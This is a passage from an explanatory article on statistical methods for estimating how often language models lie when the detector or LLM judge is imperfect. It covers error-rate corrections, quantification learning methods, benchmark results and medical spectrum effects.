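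A weak detector can make the corrected figure useless even with a reasonable number of labels. Mistral Large, one of the judges Fiedler tested, had a J of only 0.09 (interval −0.06 to 0.25) when it marked biology answers from the model Gemma 3. The interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%, which correctly reflects how little information the judge's marks gave about how many answers were right.

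### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute over this kind of uncertainty concerns a coronavirus study. In April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After reweighting the sample to match the county's population by sex, ethnicity and zip code, the team estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. That would mean there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases, and that 0.12% to 0.2% of infected people died, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with outbreaks.

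In the validation data, 399 of 401 samples known to contain no antibodies tested negative, and 103 of 122 samples known to contain them tested positive. A false positive rate of 2 in 401, or 0.5%, would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people, so about 33 of the 50 positives would be real. But if the false positive rate was actually 1.5%, all 50 could be false. A test with that rate would give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible.

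Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyzed these counts with the Bayesian model described above. Without reweighting the sample, they got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, ran the same model on the same data and got 0.09% to 1.84%, which barely excludes zero. The Lang–Reiczigel formula gives a similar interval, 0% to 2.1%. By the delta method, uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 72% of the variance in the estimate, even though the survey was far smaller than a typical sample of chatbot conversations.

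The Stanford team revised its analysis later that month using 13 sets of specificity data, with 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the revised estimates as 1.2% before reweighting (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after it (interval 1.3% to 4.7%). Having eight times as many negative samples should narrow the interval a lot, provided the test had the same false positive rate in all 13 studies.

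The false positive rate probably differed between studies, since one found no false positives in 1,102 samples and another found four in 150. In a blog post on the revised figures, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman put the unweighted interval for the infection rate at 0.3% to 2.4%, and attributed most of the extra width to the possibility that error rates vary between labs. Gelman and Carpenter then modelled that variation. With weak assumptions about how much the rates could vary, their interval was 0% to 16%. The upper end was implausibly high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out a test that missed nearly every infection. When they assumed that the rates varied only moderately, the interval shrank to 0.1% to 2.1%.

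Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the survey's data were too uncertain to evaluate its claims about unreported infections, which does not show that its headline was false. A reader who saw only the 50 positives and the reported specificity of 99.5% would have had little reason to suspect that the data were so uncertain.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an LLM judge's verdicts correct them and give the Lang–Reiczigel interval. They simulated a judge that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy from 0% to 100%.

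Another test of the method used real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the validation set. Over 100 random splits, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide may be enough to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but they would be useless for estimating the rate of something that happens in 1% of replies.

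When researchers can choose how many labels of each kind to collect, an even split is usually wasteful. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best division, which in terms of lies is

honest replies / lies ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

The first factor shifts labels toward honest replies when flags are rare, and the second shifts them toward whichever class the detector gets wrong more often. Because nobody knows the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten examples of each class to estimate the ratio.

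For the running example, Lee and colleagues' rule gives about 11 honest replies for every lie. The rule assumes that the detector is nearly perfect, so that the flag rate is close to the lie rate, but here most flags are false alarms. Minimizing the delta-method variance directly gives a ratio of about 35 to 1, though this makes little difference to the precision. With a budget of 1,200 labels and unlimited conversations, an even split gives ±1.42 points, Lee and colleagues' rule ±1.05 and the exact optimum ±1.03.

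People who can label replies could instead skip the detector and count the lies in a random sample of real replies. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for the same number of human labels. In the running example, labelling 1,000 random replies directly would give an interval of about ±0.62 points. Using 1,000 labels to measure the detector's error rates, then correcting its flag rate on unlimited conversations, would give about ±1.15 points. The second interval is wider because uncertainty about the detector's false alarms outweighs the benefit of the extra data. Prediction-powered inference, which combines labels from real use with the detector's output, is designed to avoid this loss of precision.

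How good a detector has to be depends on how common lies are. Lee and colleagues' condition requires a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity to have both at 85% or higher when half of all replies are lies, and at just over 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot replies, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

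The comparison assumes that people can label a random reply correctly, which is harder for lies than for preferences between two chatbots. To label an ordinary reply as a lie, someone has to establish what the model believed when writing it. Researchers building a validation set can avoid much of that work by creating situations where they already know whether the model is lying, for example by instructing it to lie. They can collect thousands of labels that way, but these lies may not closely resemble the ones a model tells unprompted.

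## What does quantification learning add?

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same correction by starting from a different problem. In 2005, the computer scientist George Forman pointed out that people often run a classifier over a large collection without caring about any single item in it. A company might sort its technical-support calls by type of fault just to find out how many calls each fault causes. Forman called the task of estimating the share of items in each class quantification. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) quotes his definition, in which a quantifier learns from labelled examples and then estimates these shares in a new, unlabelled set.

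González and colleagues blame the obscurity of quantification learning on the mistaken belief that the obvious way to estimate how common a class is, classifying every item and counting, is good enough.

### Why accurate classifiers miscount

A lie detector that makes fewer mistakes can still give a worse estimate of how many lies there are. Suppose one detector misses ten lies and raises ten false alarms, while another misses ten lies and raises eight. The second makes fewer mistakes, but its count is two too low, while the first one's count is exactly right because its errors cancel out. Esuli, Fabris and colleagues (2023) use these numbers in the standard textbook, *Learning to Quantify*, to argue that counting needs its own methods and measures of success.

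Classifiers also tend to reproduce the class shares in their training data. The textbook demonstrates this with nine classifiers trained to recognize positive film reviews. Each was trained on 5,000 reviews, and the positive share of the training set varied from 10% to 90% across the classifiers. The classifiers then labeled samples of 500 reviews whose true positive share ranged from 0% to 100%. The share they labeled positive fell between the true share and the training share, and was often much closer to the training share.

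This matters for lies because people who train a detector for something rare usually add as many examples of it as they can find. If half the training examples are lies but only 1% of real replies are, simply counting the replies the detector flags will probably give too high an estimate.

### From flags to scores

One invented example is enough to compare the main methods. Suppose a detector gives each reply a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 of being a lie. Half of the replies in the validation set are lies, and the probabilities are accurate on that set, so 90% of the replies that score 0.9 are lies. The new sample has 1,000 replies, and 100 of them are lies, but the researchers don't know that.

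| Score | Share of lies with this score | Share of honest replies with this score | Replies in the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 8% | 144 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 72% | 656 |

**Classify and count** flags the replies that score 0.9 and reports 14.4%, which is just the flag rate.

**Adjusted classify and count** is another name for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Here it gives (0.144 − 0.08) / (0.72 − 0.08) = 0.10. Esuli and colleagues trace it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, and note that Levy and Kass, who often get the credit, credited Gart and Buck themselves.

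**Probabilistic classify and count** averages the scores instead of counting flags, because a score of 0.9 carries more information than a flag. Here it gives (144 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.5 + 656 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 29.5%, much worse than the plain count. The scores are accurate only for a set in which half the replies are lies, so the average is too close to 50%.

**Probabilistic adjusted classify and count** corrects that average in the same way that the flag rate was corrected. In the validation set, lies have an average score of 0.756 and honest replies 0.244, so the estimate is (0.295 − 0.244) / (0.756 − 0.244), which is 10% when calculated from the unrounded averages.

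Forman also worried about where to set the threshold. A classifier trained for accuracy on a rare class may flag almost nothing, in which case the correction divides by a very small number. One of his remedies was to choose the threshold that catches half of the positives, much like the high-threshold detector in the earlier examples. Another, called median sweep, applies the correction at every possible threshold and takes the median of the results. One variant uses only thresholds where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by more than 0.25. Median sweep avoids relying on one unlucky threshold, but Esuli and colleagues see no reason in principle why the median should be closer to the truth than other estimates.

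### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a different way to use the scores in 2002. If lies are rarer in the new sample than in the validation set, every score should be lower. The size of the correction depends on the share of lies, which is unknown, so their method alternates between updating the scores from the current estimate of the share and re-estimating the share from the updated scores.

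Let rᵢ be the detector's original probability that reply i is a lie, π₀ the share of lies for which those probabilities are accurate, and πₖ the current estimate. The first step recalculates each probability:

wᵢ = rᵢ·(πₖ/π₀) / [ rᵢ·(πₖ/π₀) + (1 − rᵢ)·(1 − πₖ)/(1 − π₀) ]

The second step averages the results over all n replies:

πₖ₊₁ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The estimate starts at π₀, here 50%, so the first round leaves the scores unchanged and the new estimate is their average, 29.5%. In the second round, a reply with an original score of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.295/0.5 = 0.531 for lying and 0.1 × 0.705/0.5 = 0.141 for honesty. Dividing 0.531 by the sum of the two, 0.672, gives a new probability of lying of 0.79.

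| Round | Share of lies assumed | 0.9 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.1 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 29.5% |
| 2 | 29.5% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.8% |
| Limit | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10.0% |

The estimate is 10.3% after ten rounds and settles at 10%. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the share of lies that makes the observed scores most probable. The method also corrects the probabilities for individual replies. For example, a reply that scored 0.9 has only an even chance of being a lie.

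All of this relies on the original probabilities being calibrated, meaning that 90% of the validation replies with a score of 0.9 are lies. Suppose the detector is overconfident and gives 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 to the same three groups of replies. It ranks the replies in the same order and flags the same ones, but expectation-maximisation now gives 17.3%. If the detector is underconfident and gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate falls to zero. Adjusted classify and count still gives 10% in both cases, because it uses only the flags and their measured error rates.

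Some classifiers, such as logistic regression, tend to produce calibrated probabilities, while others need a separate calibration step on labelled data. An LLM judge's suspicion score from 0 to 100 isn't a probability until someone has checked it against labels.

### Matching the whole distribution

The remaining approach compares histograms of scores. The researchers make one histogram for known lies and one for known honest replies, then look for the mixture of the two that best matches the new sample's histogram. In the example, the new sample's histogram is 14.4%, 20% and 65.6%. Mixing 10% of the lie histogram with 90% of the honest one reproduces it exactly.

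With real data no mixture fits perfectly, so researchers need a measure of fit. The method HDy, from 2013, uses the Hellinger distance. For two histograms with bars aⱼ and bⱼ, this is the square root of the sum of (√aⱼ − √bⱼ)². A later method, DyS, allows any distance, and in the original experiments it worked best with the Topsøe distance. These methods don't need calibrated probabilities, since any score can go into a histogram.

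In the three-score example, the scores add very little to the flags. With 1,000 replies and exactly known validation rates, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points for both expectation-maximisation and the corrected flag rate, and about 1.8 for the corrected average.

The gain can be larger when the threshold is badly chosen. Suppose the detector in the running example and the high-threshold one are the same detector at two thresholds. If 1% of 100,000 replies are lies, fitting both thresholds at once gives a standard error of 0.047 percentage points, compared with 0.049 for the higher threshold alone and 0.067 for the lower. So the main benefit is not having to find a good threshold first. Fitting both doesn't remove the uncertainty about the false positive rates.

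Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, include that uncertainty in the fit. Their Bayesian method divides the scores into a few bins, four by default, and estimates the share of positives, the share of negatives and the prevalence together. If bin k contains tₖ unlabelled items, vₖ⁺ labelled positives and vₖ⁻ labelled negatives, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

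Σ [ tₖ·log(π·pₖ⁺ + (1 − π)·pₖ⁻) + vₖ⁺·log pₖ⁺ + vₖ⁻·log pₖ⁻ ]

where pₖ⁺ and pₖ⁻ are the chances that a positive and a negative item land in bin k. They tested it on simulated data and on product and film reviews, with 100 or 1,000 labelled items. Its intervals were narrower than those of an earlier Bayesian method that used only classifications, and narrower than bootstrap intervals from HDy and from the corrected average, while still containing the true share as often as they should. Expectation-maximisation sometimes matched or beat it on small samples.

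### Accurate, mistaken and lying replies

Everything so far has lumped honest mistakes together with accurate replies. Sorting replies into three classes keeps them apart. Suppose a judge's verdicts relate to the truth as follows:

| Judge's verdict | Reply is accurate | Reply is an honest mistake | Reply is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mistaken | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
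| Lying | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Call this table of numbers M, the list of true shares p, and the list of verdict shares q. Then

q = M·p

which is three equations, one for each row. If 85% of replies are accurate, 12% are mistakes and 3% are lies, the judge marks 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 3.85% of them as lies. Solving the three equations for p recovers the true shares.

The third class matters when the rate of mistakes changes. Suppose the next batch of conversations covers harder questions, so that 20% of replies are mistakes and 77% are accurate, while lies stay at 3%. The judge now marks 4.57% as lies. Someone who applies the two-class correction using the 2.1% false positive rate from the first batch will estimate that 4.2% of replies are lies and conclude that the model has become much less honest. The three-class correction still gives 3%, because M hasn't changed,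 but it needs labelled examples of all three kinds of reply and six error rates instead of two.

The equations have a unique solution only if M is invertible, which corresponds to Youden's J being nonzero. If the judge's verdicts had the same distribution for mistakes and lies, no amount of data could separate the two, though their total could still be estimated. A nearly singular M has the same effect as a small J, and solving the equations exactly can then produce negative shares.

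The usual remedy is constrained least squares. It finds the shares p that minimize the squared difference between q and M·p, with every share at least zero and all shares adding up to 1. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Learning to Quantify*, edited by del Coz, González and colleagues (2022), Mirko Bunse and Katharina Morik recommend this over inverting M. They also show that most of the methods above solve the same equation. Replacing the verdict shares in q with average probabilities gives the corrected average. HDy uses histograms instead of verdict shares and the Hellinger distance instead of the squared difference. Physicists had also been solving the equation, under the name of unfolding, to reconstruct energy spectra from indirect measurements.

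### The shared assumption

All of these corrections assume **prior shift**. Let x be everything the detector sees of a reply. Prior shift means that

P(x | lie) and P(x | honest) are the same in the validation set and the target traffic, and only the share of lies, π, may differ.

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes solar panels in one city, where 10% of buildings have them, and then counts them in other cities. The assumption holds if panels look the same in every city and so do roofs without panels.

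The methods can work under weaker assumptions. Igiraneza and colleagues assume only that the scores within each class have the same distribution in the validation set and the target traffic. The lies in the two sets could then be about different subjects, provided the detector scored them alike. The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires only that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

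If the assumption holds, the target traffic's scores are a mixture of two known distributions in unknown proportions:

P(score) = π·P(score | lie) + (1 − π)·P(score | honest)

This determines π whenever the two distributions differ. With several classes, it determines all the shares as long as no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others', with negative weights allowed. Dirk Tasche proved in 2017 that expectation-maximisation and adjusted classify-and-count are both Fisher-consistent under prior shift, which means that, unlike plain counting, they would return the exact share given unlimited data.

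Scores also allow a partial check that flags don't. In the three-score example, 20% of lies and 20% of honest replies score 0.5, so 20% of any mixture must too. If 35% of a large new sample scored 0.5, the assumption that these rates carry over would be wrong. But a good fit doesn't prove the assumption right, since a change in how honest replies score can produce the same overall scores as a change in the share of lies.

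Prior shift is a natural assumption when the class produces the data, as when an author's identity shapes the style of a text. It fits badly when the features determine the class, as when air pressure and temperature determine whether it will snow. In that case the mix of inputs may change while P(class | x) stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) reports simulations of covariate shift in which the plain average of the probabilities beat the standard corrections.

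### How the methods do in tests

Testing a quantifier requires many samples with known shares of positives, because each sample provides only one estimate to check. The artificial-prevalence protocol builds these samples from one labelled collection. For each sample, researchers choose a share, often at random between 0% and 100%, then draw positives and negatives to match it. This creates prior shift. The natural-prevalence protocol uses samples as they occur, such as a year of news stories divided into weeks. Natural samples are more realistic but require far more labelled data, so most studies use artificial ones.

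The LeQua competitions are the main public comparison. *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues) describes the second competition, which used Amazon product reviews. In the two-class task, entrants trained on 5,000 reviews, 78% of them positive, and estimated the positive share in 5,000 samples of 250 reviews each. Another task had 28 product categories, 20,000 training reviews and samples of 1,000 reviews. The organizers ran the standard methods themselves, using logistic regression as the underlying classifier. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points and the average error relative to the true share.

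| Method | Two classes: error | Two classes: relative error | 28 classes: error | 28 classes: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEy (matches smoothed distributions) | 2.0 | 10% | 1.4 | 120% |
| Expectation-maximisation | 2.1 | 11% | 1.3 | 116% |
| Histogram matching (Hellinger) | 2.2 | 11% | 1.6 | 127% |
| Probabilistic adjusted classify and count | 2.4 | 13% | 1.6 | 119% |
| Adjusted classify and count | 2.6 | 16% | 1.6 | 135% |
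| Classify and count | 8.0 | 98% | 1.7 | 231% |
| Probabilistic classify and count | 10.2 | 127% | 1.9 | 268% |

With two classes, the basic correction cuts the error by two-thirds, and later methods reduce it by only about another half a point. The best entrant, a team that combined six classifiers with DyS, had about the same error as KDEy. The organizers call binary quantification almost a "solved problem".

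That is too optimistic for rare lies. The positive share in the two-class task was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so only about one sample in a hundred had a share below 1%. An average error of two points is excellent for a share of 40% but would be useless for a share of 1%. Larger samples would remove only part of this error. The organizers' plots show that errors were highest when nearly all reviews in a sample belonged to one class.

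The 28-category task is a better guide, because almost a quarter of its true shares would be below 1%. On that task, the best standard method had an average relative error of 116%, and the best entrant had 92%. The rarest categories contribute most to these averages, so the averages don't describe a typical category, but they show that estimates for rare categories were often wrong by as much as the true share.

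Correction can also make estimates worse when the shares hardly change between training and test data. In a third task, on star ratings from one to five, each sample was 200 reviews of one product, with the ratings in their natural proportions. The uncorrected average of the probabilities came third out of eleven, and the two adjusted counts came last. The organizers attributed this to the smaller differences between training and test shares. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports a similar pattern in artificial samples, where uncorrected methods did well under moderate shift and badly under large shift. Estimating a lie rate with a detector trained on data that is half lies involves a large shift.

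The quality of the classifier matters more than the choice among corrections. In *UniLeiden at LeQua2024*, Kloos trained 76 usable versions of one classifier with different settings and ran four quantifiers on each. With the best version, expectation-maximisation was the most accurate, with an average error of 2.05 points, compared with 2.23 for DyS. But the error of expectation-maximisation was below five points with only 22 of the 76 versions, against 47 for DyS, 45 for median sweep and 44 for Kloos's own method, continuous sweep. The winners of the 28-category task in the 2022 competition used a modified form of expectation-maximisation, but in *DortmundAI at LeQua 2022* they attributed their ranking mainly to careful tuning of the classifier.

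For a lie detector whose scores nobody has calibrated on similar conversations, the adjusted count or a histogram method therefore looks safer than expectation-maximisation.

### Language models as classifiers

Researchers have recently begun applying these methods to language models' verdicts, mostly in the simplest form. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures authoritarian leanings in language models, uses an LLM judge to grade the models' free-text answers. It then corrects the share graded authoritarian with Forman's adjusted count, and its bootstrap intervals account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

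In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model sorted 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force into three classes: no evidence, uncertain evidence and strong evidence of problems such as mental ill health. The model was oversensitive, and correcting for its errors lowered the estimated prevalence of every type of vulnerability.

For LLM judges, the main advantage of the adjusted count is that the validation set can have a different mix of classes from the target. Lee and colleagues simulated a model that answers half of its questions correctly, with validation sets in which 25% to 75% of the answers were correct. The adjusted count was unbiased in every case, while several other estimators that combine a judge's verdicts with human labels were biased whenever the validation set's share of correct answers differed from the model's. This is useful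 for estimating how often models lie because lies are rare in real traffic, and a validation set with the same share of lies would need a very large number of labels to contain enough of them.

In all of those simulations, the judge made errors at the same rates on both sets. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same condition for comparing two models with one judge.

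## Why does the correction fail when error rates change between settings?

Every correction so far applies error rates measured on a validation set to flags from real conversations. Suppose a detector's specificity is 0.98 on the validation set but 0.97 in those conversations. If a model lies in 1% of its replies, the corrected rate will be about 2.3%. Collecting more conversations or labelling more validation replies won't fix this, because neither measures the detector's specificity in real conversations.

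### How large the error is

The size of the error follows from the equation for the flag rate. As before, Se′, Sp′ and J′ are the values that researchers put into the correction, here the ones from the validation set. Se, Sp and J are the true values in the target traffic, the real conversations whose share of lies they want to know. The detector flags a share of replies equal to

p = (1 − Sp) + π·J

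Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the validation values gives

(p + Sp′ − 1) / J′ = (π·J + Sp′ − Sp) / J′

Subtracting π turns this into Fiedler's formula for the error, which appeared earlier. If the two sets of error rates match, the right-hand side is just π. If they don't, the correction multiplies the true lie rate by J/J′ and then adds a constant, (Sp′ − Sp)/J′. For a model that never lies, only the constant remains, so each percentage point of lost specificity adds 1/J′ percentage points to the estimated lie rate, or 1.28 points in the running example.

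A drop in sensitivity shrinks the multiplier on the true lie rate. Suppose the detector catches 80% of lies in the validation set but only 5% of lies in actual use, with no change in specificity. J falls from 0.78 to 0.03, and a true lie rate of 1% is estimated as 0.01 × 0.03 / 0.78, or about 0.04%. A model that lied in every reply would appear to lie in less than 4% of them. If the detector flagged lies in actual use less often than honest replies, the estimate would fall as the model lied more.

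To keep the estimate within half a percentage point of a true 1%, researchers must know the specificity to within about 0.4 points, but the sensitivity only to within 39. Sensitivity can easily change by more than 39 points, though, if real lies differ from the ones in the validation set. Lower specificity can also cause a larger error, because the detector can flag any number of honest statements as lies, whereas lower sensitivity only makes it miss lies that exist.

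### Mixtures of lies and of honest replies

Error rates can change even if the detector treats each kind of reply exactly as it did before. Sensitivity is an average over kinds of lie, and specificity is an average over kinds of honest reply. Changing the mix changes the averages. Here is an invented example with two kinds of each:

| Kind of reply | Share the detector flags | Validation set | Real use |
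|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told on instruction | 95% | 80% of lies | 10% of lies |
| Lies told without instruction | 20% | 20% of lies | 90% of lies |
| Ordinary honest answers | 1% | 90% of honest replies | 80% of honest replies |
| Fiction and role-play | 11% | 10% of honest replies | 20% of honest replies |

On the validation set, the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80% and the false positive rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 2%, as in the running example. In real use, the sensitivity falls to 27.5% and the false positive rate rises to 3%.

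If 1% of real replies are lies, the corrected rate is 1.6%. The estimate is this close only because two larger errors partly cancel. The change in the mix of lies alone would have lowered the estimate to 0.33%, and the change in the mix of honest replies alone would have raised it to 2.27%. Only about 8% of the flagged replies are lies.

A changing mix of lies also distorts trends. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its replies, and its lies are split evenly between a kind that the detector catches 95% of the time and a kind it catches 20% of the time. If the developer then trains away all the easily caught lies and none of the others, the model lies half as often, but the rate corrected with the validation error rates falls by 84%. This could easily happen if the developer uses the detector, or something similar, to find the lies to train against.

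*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls a change of this kind "local covariate shift" when it affects the mix within only one class. One of its examples is estimating how common different groups of plankton are from photographs of water samples. Each group contains many species, and when a group becomes more common, often only one of its species has multiplied, so the typical member of the group looks different. If researchers labelled species instead of groups, this would be ordinary prior shift, which the corrections handle. In principle, the same fix would work for lies, using the multi-class correction with a separate class for each kind of lie. But it would require labelled examples of every kind of lie that the model tells in real use, and nobody has a list of those kinds.

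The same paper tested six methods, including the corrected count, expectation-maximisation and histogram matching, on product reviews under several types of shift. None was robust to every type of shift.

### Spectrum effects in medicine

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem in medical testing in 1978, the year the Rogan–Gladen paper came out. They pointed out that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if the study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect.

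Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a simulation to explain why a test's error rates change between populations. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures glucose with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to the cut-off, and its error rates depend on how many such people there are. When the simulation shifted the whole population's values upward, making disease more common, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, with each varying by about 30 percentage points. The shape of the distribution also mattered. With 20% of people ill, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% if everyone came from one bell-shaped population, but 98% and 99% if the sick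 and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

Beliefs also come in degrees, so lying probably has borderline cases. Someone building a validation set will prefer facts the model clearly knows, because only then is a false statement clearly a lie. In real use, a model may assert something it only half disbelieves. Some honest replies may also resemble lies for unrelated reasons, much as a blood test for heart failure can give high readings in people with kidney failure.

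Studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately are especially likely to overstate a test's accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the general population is infected, the Rogan–Gladen formula with the first study's figures gives about 12%, because the extra missed cases offset more than half of the extra false positives. If 1% is infected and the test's true error rates are still those found in the second study, the formula gives 6%.

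Such differences are common in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which combined at least ten studies of one medical test, for a total of 416 studies. The reviewers checked whether a test's error rates varied with how common the disease was among the people studied. In 8 of the 23, they found a statistically significant association, always with lower specificity where the disease was more common. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. Sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 points between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis.

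In the meta-analysis of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, the prevalence of clots ranged from 25% to 82%. As prevalence increased, the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Someone who applied the error rates from the high end to patients at the low end would estimate that about −40% of them had clots.

A later analysis of 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews found the same pattern for specificity and a clearer one for sensitivity. In the quarter of studies where the disease was most common, the odds that the test detected a sick person were 1.47 times as high as in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If a test cleared 98% of healthy people where the disease was rarest, it would clear about 96% where it was most common, which doubles the false alarm rate.

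Prevalence can't cause these changes by itself, because sensitivity depends only on people with the disease and specificity only on people without it. The most likely explanation is that places with more disease also have a different mix of patients. A hospital sees more severe cases than a family doctor does, and its patients without the disease are more likely to have symptoms that made someone suspect it.

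It is harder to predict which way a lie detector's error rates will move. Its validation set usually resembles the study with two clinics more than a sample of patients from one hospital, because researchers produce or collect the lies and the honest replies separately. Experience in medicine suggests that such a set will overstate both sensitivity and specificity. In that case the correction will leave out some real lies and count some honest replies as lies, so the corrected rate could be too high or too low.

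### One judge, two models

Error rates can also differ between two models that answer the same questions. Fiedler studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another, which halves the labelling needed. In his simulations, one model was truly five percentage points more accurate than the other, and J for the less accurate model was 0.3. As J for the more accurate model rose above 0.3, the corrected difference became more biased. Once J differed by 0.3 between the models, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

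Fiedler then tried this on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. A judge saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Because the questions have answer keys, Fiedler knew the true accuracy of both models. He measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct the judge's verdicts on both models' answers to the remaining questions. This imitates the situation of a developer who has labels for an old model and wants to evaluate a new one without collecting more.

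The table gives J for each model's answers, followed by Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | Judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True difference | Raw | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
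| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges rated it far below Qwen, and the correction widened the gap. The 95% interval for Mistral Large's corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen was better. Mistral Large recognized 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The correction assumed 98.8% for both, so it counted the correct answers that the judge missed as wrong. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%. The bias formula predicts a corrected estimate of about 31%, and the actual estimate was 24%.

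The correction made the difference worse in every row of the table. With shared error rates, the correction just divides the raw difference by J′, which is below 1. If the raw difference is already too large or has the wrong sign, this division exaggerates it. Fiedler shows that no other estimator can avoid the division if it has labels from only one of the models.

In biology, a researcher could have detected the problem by checking J, which clearly differed between the models. In maths, the same check would have found no significant evidence of a problem, because the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Yet the corrected intervals put Gemma 3 behind by 3 to 16 points with one judge and by 1 to 11 with the other, even though the models were almost equally accurate. When the true difference is small, a change in J too small to detect can still determine which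 model appears better. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

The raw difference between two models can be right even when the estimate for each model is far off. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave a difference of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but they put both models' accuracy at about 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

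Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this bias, but it doubles the labelling and can leave the intervals too wide to be useful. In biology with Mistral Large, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Separate measurement also doesn't protect against other changes. Fiedler notes that comparing J between models won't reveal whether a model's answers in real use differ from its labelled ones.

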